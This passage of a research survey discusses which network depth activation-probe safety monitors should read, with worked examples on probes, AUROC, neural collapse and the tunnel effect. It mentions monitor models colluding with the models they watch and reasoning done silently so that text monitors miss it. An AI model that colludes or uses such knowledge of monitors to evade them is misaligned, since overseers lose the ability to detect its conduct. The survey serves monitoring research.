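# Which network depth should safety monitors read from?

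## What a monitor reads, and why the layer matters

A safety monitor flags dangerous or dishonest behaviour while a language model runs. Most monitors read text. Others read activations, the numbers a model computes internally, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations while the model stays fixed. A large model computes its activations in dozens of successive layers, so anyone who builds such a monitor has to choose which layer to read. A common argument for ruling out the last layer is that its geometry mostly reflects the training objective (predicting the next piece of text) and not the model's reasoning.

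The choice of layer already affects deployed systems. Wu and Wei describe probes as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time (*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, 2026). Google has added them to production deployments of Gemini (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

### Why read activations when the text is there

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which one frontier model reviews another's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text in which the other model plans those actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, presents this text as an unusual opportunity for safety, because a monitor can search it for signs of bad intent.

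Monitors can read a model's reasoning as text only as long as the model writes it down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the AISI post, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads only text misses all of that reasoning, but the reasoning still passes through the activations. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) states a similar premise for safety probing, that some safety-relevant structure may be easier to read from a model's internals than to draw out through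 its behaviour.

Probes also need very little computation, because they use activations the monitored model has already produced while replying. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to spot conversations that could lead to significant harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models doing the same job, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, raise the concern that a language model acting as monitor might collude with the model it watches, and that the monitoring prompt itself could trigger this. A probe that needs no extra prompt avoids that trigger.

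It is less clear that activations expose dangers that no text monitor could catch. Tillman and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, found that probes on GPT-4o detected wrong answers to obscure factual questions much better than GPT-4o did when asked directly. But they gave the model no chance to reason before it replied, so the comparison favors the probes. McKenzie and colleagues leave the question open. In May 2026, AISI warned that both human-interpretable internal representations and text-based reasoning are contingent features of today's systems and may not last.

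### From a token to a prediction

Current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as a running sum, which is the easiest way to see what a probe can read.

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". The model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the token "is", an embedding matrix supplies a vector of several thousand numbers, the same vector in every prompt. A stack of blocks, or layers, then modifies it. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. Both add their results to the vector:

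h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. At "is", the first hidden state represents only that word. Attention in some later block adds information from "France" and "capital". After the last block, the model normalises the vector to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities, so a token with a logit 3 points above another's is about 20 times as probable (e³ ≈ 20.1). Here "Paris" should have the highest probability.

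Elhage and colleagues note that information a block adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later block deletes it, though they saw hints that some components do delete information. They also found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions. The final hidden state therefore has room for much besides the next-token scores, which bears on the case against reading from the last layer. Whether a model keeps anything else there has to be measured.

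### What counts as the final layer

Studies count layers differently, which can confuse comparisons. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the library many researchers use to extract hidden states returns one for the embedding plus one for each layer, so a 32-layer model yields 33, and entry 0 comes before any block has run. The same documentation notes that some models normalise the last hidden state before returning it. Normalisation changes lengths and distances, so a sudden jump in geometry at the last entry may come from the library rather than the last block. Strictly, "final layer" means the hidden state after the last block and before normalisation.

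Off-by-one shifts in layer numbering are common too. In *TRACE* (2026), layer 20 is the output of the block that the code numbers 19. A one-layer shift moves the reading point by 1.25% of the network's depth in an 80-layer model and by 3.6% in a 28-layer model.

Relative depth, a layer's number divided by the total number of layers, lets readers compare positions in models of different sizes. Layer 22 of 80 is at 27.5% depth, and McKenzie and colleagues' probe, at layer 31 of 80, is at about 39%. These figures still need care because the scale can vary. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video-language models, sampled states at fixed fractions of the network from 0.40 to 0.90, but for one set of results it rescaled the axis so that the deepest sampled layer was at 1.0. A probe at 0.40 was then labelled 0.44 or 0.45, though it was still at the same layer.

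The term "late layers" is even looser. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses it for about two-thirds depth, and a finding about "late layers" in that sense is not evidence about the final layer. It is safer to keep the term for roughly the last quarter of the blocks and to give a percentage wherever possible.

### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, researchers run labelled examples through the model, save the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token, and fit a weight vector w and an offset b. The probe's output is

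p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any score to a number p between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the property is present.

Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses three. Let h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.4, −1) and b = −0.2. Then w·h = 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7, the score is 0.5, and p = 0.62. Suppose h came from a deceptive reply, so the correct answer is 1. The training loss, binary cross-entropy, measures the gap between p and the correct answer, and here it is −ln 0.62 = 0.47. Training then shifts the weights along h in proportion to the error of 0.38. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become about (1.18, 0.21, −0.91) and the offset about −0.01, and the same hidden state now gets p = 0.84. Training repeats this over all the examples. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure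 in Hidden States* (2026), which studies whether a model registers hostile instructions planted in its input, uses this loss to train a separate probe for each layer.

A linear probe responds to only one direction. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that moving the hidden state at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. With the original weights above, the quite different state (3, −3, 0.5) also scores 0.5. A failed linear probe therefore shows that a property can't be read linearly at that layer, but the information may still be there in a nonlinear form. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

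### How researchers score a probe

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three deceptive replies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four honest ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The deceptive reply scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Wu and Wei use the remaining gap, 1 − AUROC, which shows that going from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the error.

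A working monitor needs a threshold, but AUROC doesn't depend on one. With the threshold at 0.45, the toy detector catches two of the three deceptive replies and also flags one of the four honest ones, a false positive rate of 25%. That rate would be unworkable for a service with millions of users, and a detector can have this problem even when its AUROC is high. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had average AUROCs above 0.91 on their test sets, yet the best of them caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%. The best language-model monitor caught 55%.

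Results also depend on where the test data come from. Out-of-distribution tests, which use data that differ in kind from the training data, expose probes that have learned the wrong thing. Tillman and Mossing trained on English passages and tested on other languages, while McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic conversations and tested mostly on real ones. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on a set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). On held-out prompts from that set, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. This is a hazard when choosing a layer, because a comparison on narrow data may favor the depth at which alarming words are easiest to read.

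### Token position is a separate choice

A hidden state belongs to a layer and to a token, and a prompt may have thousands of tokens. Some probes read only the last token. Others average over all tokens, take the highest score, or learn how to weight the tokens. These choices can matter more than depth. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, trained probes to predict the next move of language models navigating a grid. In one model, GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. Reading at well-chosen tokens instead of random ones raised accuracy by 0.12 to 0.16 at every layer, and by up to 0.25 in a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

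No single rule for choosing or combining tokens works best in every case. *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (2026), which probes for fabricated content, reports that reading the last token beat averaging over tokens by 0.04 to 0.24 AUROC. McKenzie and colleagues found the last token consistently poor, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers fit the probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds that taking the highest score over tokens always did worse than reading the last token, but it fitted its directions only at the last token.

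The token position a probe reads can also affect which layer looks best. If every prompt ends with the same token, the embedding at that position is identical in all of them, and a last-token probe at layer 0 must score exactly 0.5. Its score can rise only once attention has carried information over from earlier tokens. The rise across layers therefore partly reflects when the information reached the last token, and a probe on the earlier tokens might have found it several layers sooner. Some designs separate the choice of layer from the choice of how to read the tokens. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) holds the layer fixed at 48 and compares four ways of combining tokens, while *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) finds the best layer separately for each way of reading them.

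### The claim in three parts

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) states the argument against the last layer compactly. It leaves the final two layers out of an analysis because attention there "reflects output formation rather than reasoning computation", though it adds that its main result does not depend on the exclusion. As advice for monitors, the argument contains three claims:

- (a) Geometry: the training objective is the main influence on how hidden states are arranged at the final layer.
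- (b) Readability: a probe can read the model's reasoning more easily at earlier layers.
- (c) Placement: monitors should therefore read earlier layers.

Each claim can be false while the others are true. For example, a final hidden state might have two coordinates. The first is +100 or −100 depending on the next token, and the second is +1 for deceptive replies and −1 for honest ones. Next-token prediction accounts for 99.99% of the variance, so the geometry claim is true, but a probe that reads the second coordinate classifies every reply correctly.

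Tight clustering among final-layer states that predict the same token would support the geometry claim, and large differences among those states would count against it. Image classifiers show similar clustering late in training, which is called neural collapse. It would support the claim further if two models with the same architecture but different objectives differed mainly in their last layers.

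Testing how readability changes with depth requires training the same kind of probe on the same examples and tokens at every layer. To support the claim that readability peaks before the final layer, probe performance must be highest at an earlier layer and then drop at the final layer by more than it varies between training runs. If performance stays flat to the last layer, that is evidence against the claim. The choice of label also matters, because results from a probe for a prompt's topic are weak evidence about reasoning.

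The claim about placement is the hardest of the three to establish. Even if reasoning is most readable at mid-depth, a monitor may be meant to detect something else, such as what the model is about to write, which could be clearest near the output. Settling the claim would require comparing monitors at different depths on out-of-distribution data, at a low false positive rate, with the layer fixed before the test. Experiments that alter the hidden state along the probe's direction also help, since they can show whether what the probe reads affects the model's behavior. If the best depth varies widely between models or tasks, or if a monitor that combines several layers outperforms every single-layer monitor, "read earlier" is poor advice even if the first two claims are true.

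## Neural collapse in image classifiers

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears in the final layer of an image classifier when training continues long after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training images. The vectors for all images with the same label converge to a single point, and the points for different labels spread out symmetrically. It is the clearest known case of a training objective determining the geometry of a final layer, and a probe on that layer can fail completely.

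An image classifier ends in a linear map that has the same role as a language model's unembedding. It gives each class c the score w_c·h + b_c, where h is the final-layer vector, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how h changes over a long training run. They used three families of convolutional networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven datasets, from handwritten digits to the thousand object types of ImageNet. They trained 480 networks at various learning rates and kept the best one for each of the 21 combinations. Every dataset had the same number of images per class, and training lasted 300 or 350 passes over the data. For much of that time the networks classified at least 99.6% of their training images correctly. Cross-entropy reaches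 zero only when the right class gets a probability of exactly 1, so the loss can still fall at that stage and the vectors keep moving.

### The four properties

Let μ_c be the average final-layer vector over the training images of class c, μ_G the average over all training images, and C the number of classes. Papyan and colleagues found that four things happened together as training went on:

1. The vectors of each class converged on their class mean. The within-class covariance Σ_W, which is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ, went to zero.
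2. Seen from the overall mean, the class means became equally long and equally far apart. The length ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ became the same for every class, and the cosine of the angle between any two classes approached −1/(C − 1).
3. The classifier's weights lined up with the class means, so that w_c became proportional to μ_c − μ_G.
4. The classifier's decision became the same as picking the nearest class mean: the class with the largest w_c·h + b_c is the class with the smallest ‖h − μ_c‖.

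They tracked the first property with tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Σ_B is the covariance of the class means and † marks the pseudo-inverse. This quantity measures the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, so it can be very small without being zero.

Mathematicians call the arrangement in the second property a simplex equiangular tight frame. With two classes, the vectors point in opposite directions. With three, they are 120 degrees apart, and with four, they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. This is the widest equal spacing possible. If C vectors of length 1 have the same angle θ between every pair, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)cos θ. This can't be negative, so cos θ can't be less than −1/(C − 1). With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees, and with a thousand it is barely over 90.

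### Why cross-entropy with weight decay favours collapse

The standard explanation leaves out most of the network. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, treat each final-layer vector as a free variable that training can set directly, on the grounds that a large enough network can produce almost any vector for any image. The loss is then

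average cross-entropy of (Wh + b) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

where W holds the classifier's weights and H holds all the final-layer vectors. The last three terms stand in for weight decay, the usual practice of pulling a network's parameters towards zero during training. Real weight decay acts on the weights of every layer and not on h itself, but small weights also keep h small. When Zhu and colleagues trained networks both ways, collapse looked much the same.

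They proved that if the classes are balanced and h has at least as many dimensions as there are classes, every global minimum of this loss has the collapsed, symmetric form. Informally, if W and b are held fixed, the vector for one dog photograph contributes a cross-entropy term for the label "dog" and a penalty on its own squared length. The sum of these terms is the same function for every dog photograph, because it doesn't depend on what the photograph shows. The function is strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point, and all the dog vectors end up there.

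The penalties also explain why weights and means align. For given lengths of w and h, the score w·h is highest when the two are parallel, so parallel vectors reach a given score with the smallest penalty. Since longer vectors are penalized more, the remaining way to widen the gap between the scores of the right and wrong classes is to increase the angles between classes. When each class has the same number of images, the best compromise is the widest angle that all pairs of classes can share.

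Zhu and colleagues also proved that when h has more dimensions than there are classes, this loss has no other local minima in which training could get stuck. In their experiments, three quite different optimisers all produced collapse in a ResNet-18. In another test, they gave random labels to every image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks that were large enough memorised the labels and still collapsed. In those networks, a training image's position depended only on its label, which is very strong support for the geometry claim.

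Newer theory includes the rest of the network. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that wide networks trained with weight decay collapse, and a 2026 proof that collapse is globally optimal in deep regularised ResNets and transformers. But a real training run may stop well short of the global optimum, which is the lowest point of the loss.

### Indoor and outdoor dogs

Suppose a network sorts photographs into dogs, cats and cars, and its final-layer vectors have three coordinates. After collapse the class means could be

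- dog: (1, 0, 0)
- cat: (−0.5, 0.87, 0)
- car: (−0.5, −0.87, 0)

The three class means lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If each mean has length 1 and each weight vector is four times its class mean, a dog photograph scores 4 for "dog" and −2 for each of the other classes, and the softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.995.

Before the collapse was complete, dogs photographed indoors sat at (1, 0, 0.3) and dogs photographed outdoors at (1, 0, −0.3). A probe with weights (0, 0, 10) scores them 3 and −3, which correspond to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 that the photograph was taken indoors. The third coordinate doesn't affect the classifier's scores, because all three of the classifier's weight vectors have a zero there, but it does add to the length penalty. In the simplified model, if each training step shrinks that coordinate by 1%, it falls from 0.3 to about 0.002 after 500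 steps and keeps falling.

Once indoor and outdoor dogs both sit at exactly (1, 0, 0), any probe, even a nonlinear one, must give them the same output, so its AUROC on dogs is 0.5. An earlier layer may still separate them. If indoor dogs sit at (0.6, 0.2, 0.8) there and outdoor dogs at (0.6, 0.2, −0.7), the probe with weights (0, 0, 10) still separates them perfectly.

In this example, if most of the cars were photographed outdoors, a final-layer probe tested on all three classes would score above 0.5 just by recognising cars. A deception probe could similarly score well by tracking what the model is about to output, so a fair test has to compare cases that share an output. A coordinate with very little variance can also still be readable. When the third coordinate has shrunk to ±0.002, a probe with weights (0, 0, 1500) still gives scores of 3 and −3, provided that other variation along that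 coordinate is even smaller. The usual measure of collapse does not capture this, because it compares the spread within a class with the distance between classes, not with the noise in the same direction.

### The tunnel effect

Neural collapse describes the final layer, but choosing a layer for a probe also requires knowing how early the compression starts. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Tunnel Effect*, using fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and CINIC-10 (a larger set with CIFAR-10's ten classes). They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the image's class and, unless noted otherwise, averaged results over three runs.

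They also computed each layer's numerical rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which its vectors vary appreciably. They did this by counting the singular values of the covariance matrix that were above a thousandth of the largest. A layer whose vectors had collapsed to ten symmetric points would have a rank of 9.

Probe accuracy climbed in the early layers, which the paper calls the extractor, then barely changed across the many remaining layers, which it calls the tunnel. The paper defines the tunnel's start as the layer where the probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, or 98% on a stricter definition. In VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the tunnel began at layer 7 of 19.

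| Network | Trained on | Tunnel start (95%) | Tunnel start (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 (31% depth) | 5 (38%) |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 (37%) | 7 (37%) |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 (42%) | 8 (42%) |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 (37%) | 7 (37%) |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 (59%) | 29 (85%) |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 (85%) | 30 (88%) |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 (50%) | 17 (50%) |

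Inside the tunnel, the rank in the fully connected networks and VGGs fell to about the number of classes. In VGG-19, the vectors of each class drew together while the classes moved apart, much as in neural collapse but spread over a dozen layers. Unlike neural collapse, the drop in rank in VGG-19's deeper layers came within the first 75 training steps, long before the network had learned to classify its training images.

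The compression lowered accuracy on other tasks but not on the one the network was trained on. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted new probes to tell apart ten CIFAR-100 classes the networks had never seen. Accuracy rose through the extractor and fell through the tunnel, roughly following the rank. In most experiments, the best layer to probe was the last one before the tunnel. In VGG-19, the decline began around layer 7 for every outside dataset they tried. It was mildest for STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

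They plotted these losses without giving percentages, but a related experiment gives an idea of their size. They trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. A new linear classifier for the first five classes reached 74.4% accuracy on the vectors entering the tunnel and 56.1% on the vectors leaving it.

Adding layers mostly lengthened the tunnel. In fully connected networks of different depths, the tunnel always began at the fourth layer, which is a smaller fraction of the total depth in a deeper network. If language models behaved like this, a good probe position in a small model would be too deep in a large one if carried over as a percentage of depth. ResNets had shorter tunnels than the other networks. Masarczyk and colleagues suggest that skip connections, which add each block's input to its output as in a transformer's residual stream, may play a role. If so,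 ResNets are the closest comparison to language models.

### Fine structure that survives collapse

Trained networks keep some of the within-class variation that disappears in the theory, and Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) showed in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that this variation can carry a lot of information. They merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on only the merged labels. By the standard measures, the network collapsed to five clusters, but each cluster consisted of two smaller ones that matched the original classes. These smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes over the data.

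To find out how much had survived, they projected the final-layer vectors of each merged class onto two dimensions, split them into two groups with an automatic clustering method, and used the groups as labels for a linear probe. Although the network's training labels had never distinguished an airplane from a dog, the probe identified the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

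This was an easy case because airplanes and dogs have little in common. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 natural groups of CIFAR-100, only some of the distinctions within groups survived. Bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and crabs mixed with lobsters. The fine structure also depended on the learning rate and weight decay, and in their merged-class tests it appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG. It is therefore hard to predict whether the indoor and outdoor dogs would remain distinguishable, though a subtle difference within a class is more likely to vanish than a large one.

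Other work also finds information that the labels don't require. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that when networks have memorised wrong labels, the true labels can still be recovered from the outputs of their layers without changing any weights. Zhu and colleagues' random-label networks looked fully determined by their labels, but their measurements did not test for this kind of leftover information. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* goes further and concludes that measurements of feature layers do not support the full collapse hypothesis.

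The theorems concern training images, but a deployed monitor reads only new inputs. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) confirmed collapse on training data but found that it failed on test data, for example with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The evidence is mixed, since Yang and colleagues cite another group that found collapse carried over to test images and even to new classes. If test vectors keep more spread than training vectors, a final-layer probe has more information to use in deployment than the training-set geometry suggests.

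### What strengthens or weakens the tunnel

All the tunnel experiments used images of 32 by 32 pixels. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effect also occurs in more realistic conditions. They trained 64 networks, mostly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and fitted 8,604 linear probes. Their main measure, the percentage of performance retained, was the accuracy of a probe on the final-layer vector divided by the accuracy of a probe at the best layer, averaged over eight datasets the networks were not trained on. By this measure, 39 networks had strong tunnels (less than 80% retained), 13 had medium ones, 8 had weak ones and 4 had practically none.

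The number of training classes had the largest effect on the share retained. Spreading a fixed total of 10,000 images over more classes greatly reduced the tunnel, while adding images per class did little. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average share retained from 64% to 78%. Extra depth lowered the share, from 89% in an 11-layer VGG variant to 69% in a 17-layer one. Higher resolution had a small positive effect on this measure. The choice between a convolutional network and a vision transformer mattered least.

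Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had weak ones. They therefore proposed a revised hypothesis, that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and takes up the whole network when the data are diverse enough. When they repeated the two-task experiment with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet images, they got the opposite result from Masarczyk and colleagues. At low resolution, retraining recovered 51.4% accuracy on the first task with the tunnel attached and 45.6% without it.

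They also criticise the original definition of the tunnel. In one of their networks, the probe for the training classes reached 95% of its final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on outside datasets had been falling since layer 9. Using the first figure to place a probe would have put it five layers too late.

### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

Uselis and Oh (*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, 2025) kept the classes the same and changed the images, for example by adding noise or altering which colours went with which digits. They trained linear classifiers at different layers on the shifted data. In ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the layer just before the network's own classifier by 1.6 to 16.8 percentage points on four datasets. In vision transformers, which are more like language models, the difference ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points on three datasets.

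The largest recent study found a similar pattern. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 90,000 probes on 15 pretrained vision transformers of up to 7 billion parameters, using 18 datasets. They compared the final layer's residual stream with every other reading point, including points inside the blocks. The advantage of the best reading point grew as the test data moved further from what the models had handled well (a rank correlation of 0.87 with the difficulty of the dataset). The best depth moved earlier when they corrupted the test images more heavily. The advantage was smaller in model families with more pretraining, with the best reading point removing 15.7% of the errors in the family with the least pretraining and 7.6% in the family with the most. Odonnat and colleagues note that these are correlations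 across models that differ in many ways.

When the data differed a lot from the pretraining data, accuracy peaked at a middle layer, but after Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned the model on those data, accuracy rose all the way to the last layers. This fits the neural collapse explanation, in which late layers keep the information needed to predict the training labels and may lose the rest. A final layer can be the best place to read a property the model was trained to output but a poor place to read anything else.

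They also found that the position within a block matters as well as the depth. Across the vision models, the best reading point was most often inside the feed-forward part of the last block, before the block writes its result back to the residual stream. Always reading there recovered 42% of the available improvement, while searching for the best layer of the residual stream recovered 32%. A weak result from the final hidden state therefore doesn't prove that the last block has lost the information.

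### Conditions that language models do not meet

The theory and the strongest experiments rest on conditions that hold for small image classifiers and fail for a language model predicting the next token:

- There are few classes. The symmetric arrangement needs at least C − 1 dimensions, and Zhu and colleagues' theorem assumes at least C. Llama-3.3-70B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and only 8,192 numbers in each hidden state.
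- The classes are balanced. In text, a handful of tokens are extremely common and most are rare.
- Each input has one correct label, so the training loss can approach zero. Many tokens can follow "She opened the", and a model that predicts well has to divide its probability among them.
- Training repeats the same examples hundreds of times, whereas pretraining on text typically goes over most documents once or a few times.

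*Unpacking Softmax* (2025) also links collapse to a setting of the loss, the softmax temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. Harun and colleagues' results on diversity suggest that a model trained on a large part of the internet should have a short tunnel or none, though they tested only vision models. But a language model fine-tuned for many passes to answer "safe" or "unsafe" meets most of the conditions above, and a final-layer probe on it for anything other than the verdict would be at real risk of failing. Image classifiers show one way the last layer could lose information, but only measurements on language models can establish how much is lost in ordinary language models.

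## Final-layer geometry measured in language models

Next-token prediction is a classification task with one class per token, but it meets none of the conditions that lead small image classifiers to neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) reports the first large test of how far the final layer of language models moves towards it anyway.

The training data was TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It contains 29,233 different tokens, each treated as a class. The widest model had 1,024 dimensions in each hidden state, so every model had at least 28 classes per dimension. Tokens had an average of 16,000 examples each, with a standard deviation of over 32,000. More than half of the training sequences began with "Once upon a time", but a comma followed in only about three quarters of those.

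That last fact rules out full collapse. A model computes the same hidden state whenever the opening words are the same, but that state belongs to the comma's class in one story and to a different token's class in another. If every class had shrunk to its own point, this one vector would have to equal two different points. The loss can't reach zero either, because the best possible prediction gives the comma a probability of 0.75, which makes the average loss at that position at least 0.56 (−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25).

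### Small models move towards collapse

Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, varying width, depth, weight decay and the number of passes over the data (one to ten). In larger and longer-trained models, the hidden states for each next token were less spread out relative to the distances between tokens. The class means, which are the average hidden states for each next token, also covered the sphere more evenly, and the model's prediction agreed more often with the nearest class mean. The unembedding vectors did not line up with the class means, although they do in image classifiers.

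Models closer to collapse also had lower validation loss. To check that this was not just an effect of model size, Wu and Papyan compared 21 copies of a two-layer model that differed only in the order of their training data. The spread within classes explained 19% of the variation in validation loss (p = 0.049), and agreement with the nearest class mean explained 49%.

Wu and Papyan's measure of spread changes with the length of the hidden states. Abrahao (2026) describes this weakness in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, having found it in an earlier version of the same work. The usual ratio divides the variance within two classes by the squared distance between their means, so it has no units. Wu and Papyan divided by the squared distance a second time, to give more weight to classes that are hard to tell apart. If every hidden state doubles in length and nothing else changes, the usual ratio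 stays the same but theirs falls to a quarter.

Wu and Papyan report that class means get longer in wider and longer-trained models, so this growth may account for part of the apparent collapse. Abrahao had used the doubly divided ratio on Pythia, a family of open research models, and found a 145-fold improvement with scale. The difference in width between the smallest and largest models accounted for a factor of 64, and under the usual ratio the trend was flat or slightly reversed. Wu and Papyan's comparison of 21 equally wide copies is less exposed to this problem.

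### Geometry that follows the possible next tokens

Christos Thrampoulidis and co-authors have developed a theory that allows for several valid continuations. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, group identical contexts together and label each one with the frequencies of the tokens that follow it. Like Zhu and colleagues' analysis of image classifiers, theirs treats each hidden state as a free variable. They find that after very long training, the logits split into two parts:

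logits ≈ L_in + s · L_mm

L_in sets the odds among the tokens that follow a context. L_mm separates those tokens from the ones that never follow it, and its scale s keeps growing during training. Because L_mm depends on which tokens can follow and not on how often they do, the representations of contexts with the same set of possible next tokens end up pointing in the same direction.

The training objective can make two hidden states almost parallel even though a probe can still distinguish them. Suppose, for example, that only "door" or "window" ever follows either of two contexts, and that "door" follows the first 90% of the time and the second 50%. Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 1) for "door", (1, −1) for "window" and (−1, 0) for every other token. The hidden state (s, 1.1) then gives "door" a logit 2.2 above that of "window", for odds of about nine to one, and (s, 0) gives even odds.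 The cosine of the angle between the two states is 0.994 at s = 10 and approaches 1 as s grows, but a probe on the second coordinate still tells them apart perfectly.

Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, trained until its loss was almost at the minimum. The angles between its hidden states closely matched those they had calculated from the text alone. The analysis assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens and far longer training than large models get, so for large models it describes a tendency rather than the end state.

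### When meaning appears before collapse

A passage of several thousand tokens normally appears only once, with a single next token, so its hidden state has no set of alternatives to reflect. Collapse theory then predicts that hidden states depend only on the next token and retain nothing of the input's meaning, which is clearly not true of language models. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this mismatch in *Structure Before Collapse*, using three toy languages in which every context has exactly one correct continuation.

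In the simplest language, an input consists of a unique number, a shade and a kind of shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle", which has the label "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight labels, with 100 inputs each. Full collapse would put red circles as far from red squares as from blue stars, whereas a geometry based on meaning would put them closer to red squares. After 30 passes over the data, the final-layer similarities followed meaning, but by 10,000 passes they had moved towards full collapse. The largest models showed both stages most clearly.

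A simplified model explains the early stage. Changing the vector for "red" moves every red input, while changing the vector for number 768 moves only one input. In the first training step, a red-circle input moves towards the output vector for "red circle" with a weight of 201. It moves towards the vectors for the other three red shapes and "blue circle" with a weight of 100 each, and towards the vectors for the other blue shapes with a weight of 0. The unique numbers matter only later, when training fits each input to its own label.

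At the end of training, the label pattern was generally strongest near the output. This gives some support to the geometry claim, but the contrast with earlier layers was not clear-cut. In the simplest language, meaning could remain visible in early and middle layers after the final layer had shifted to the label pattern. In the other two languages, which had a more realistic grammar, the upper layers often showed both meaning and the label pattern strongly. *Structure Before Collapse* leaves open whether any of this happens when a model sees mostly fresh text rather than the same examples 10,000 times.

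### The three-way variance split

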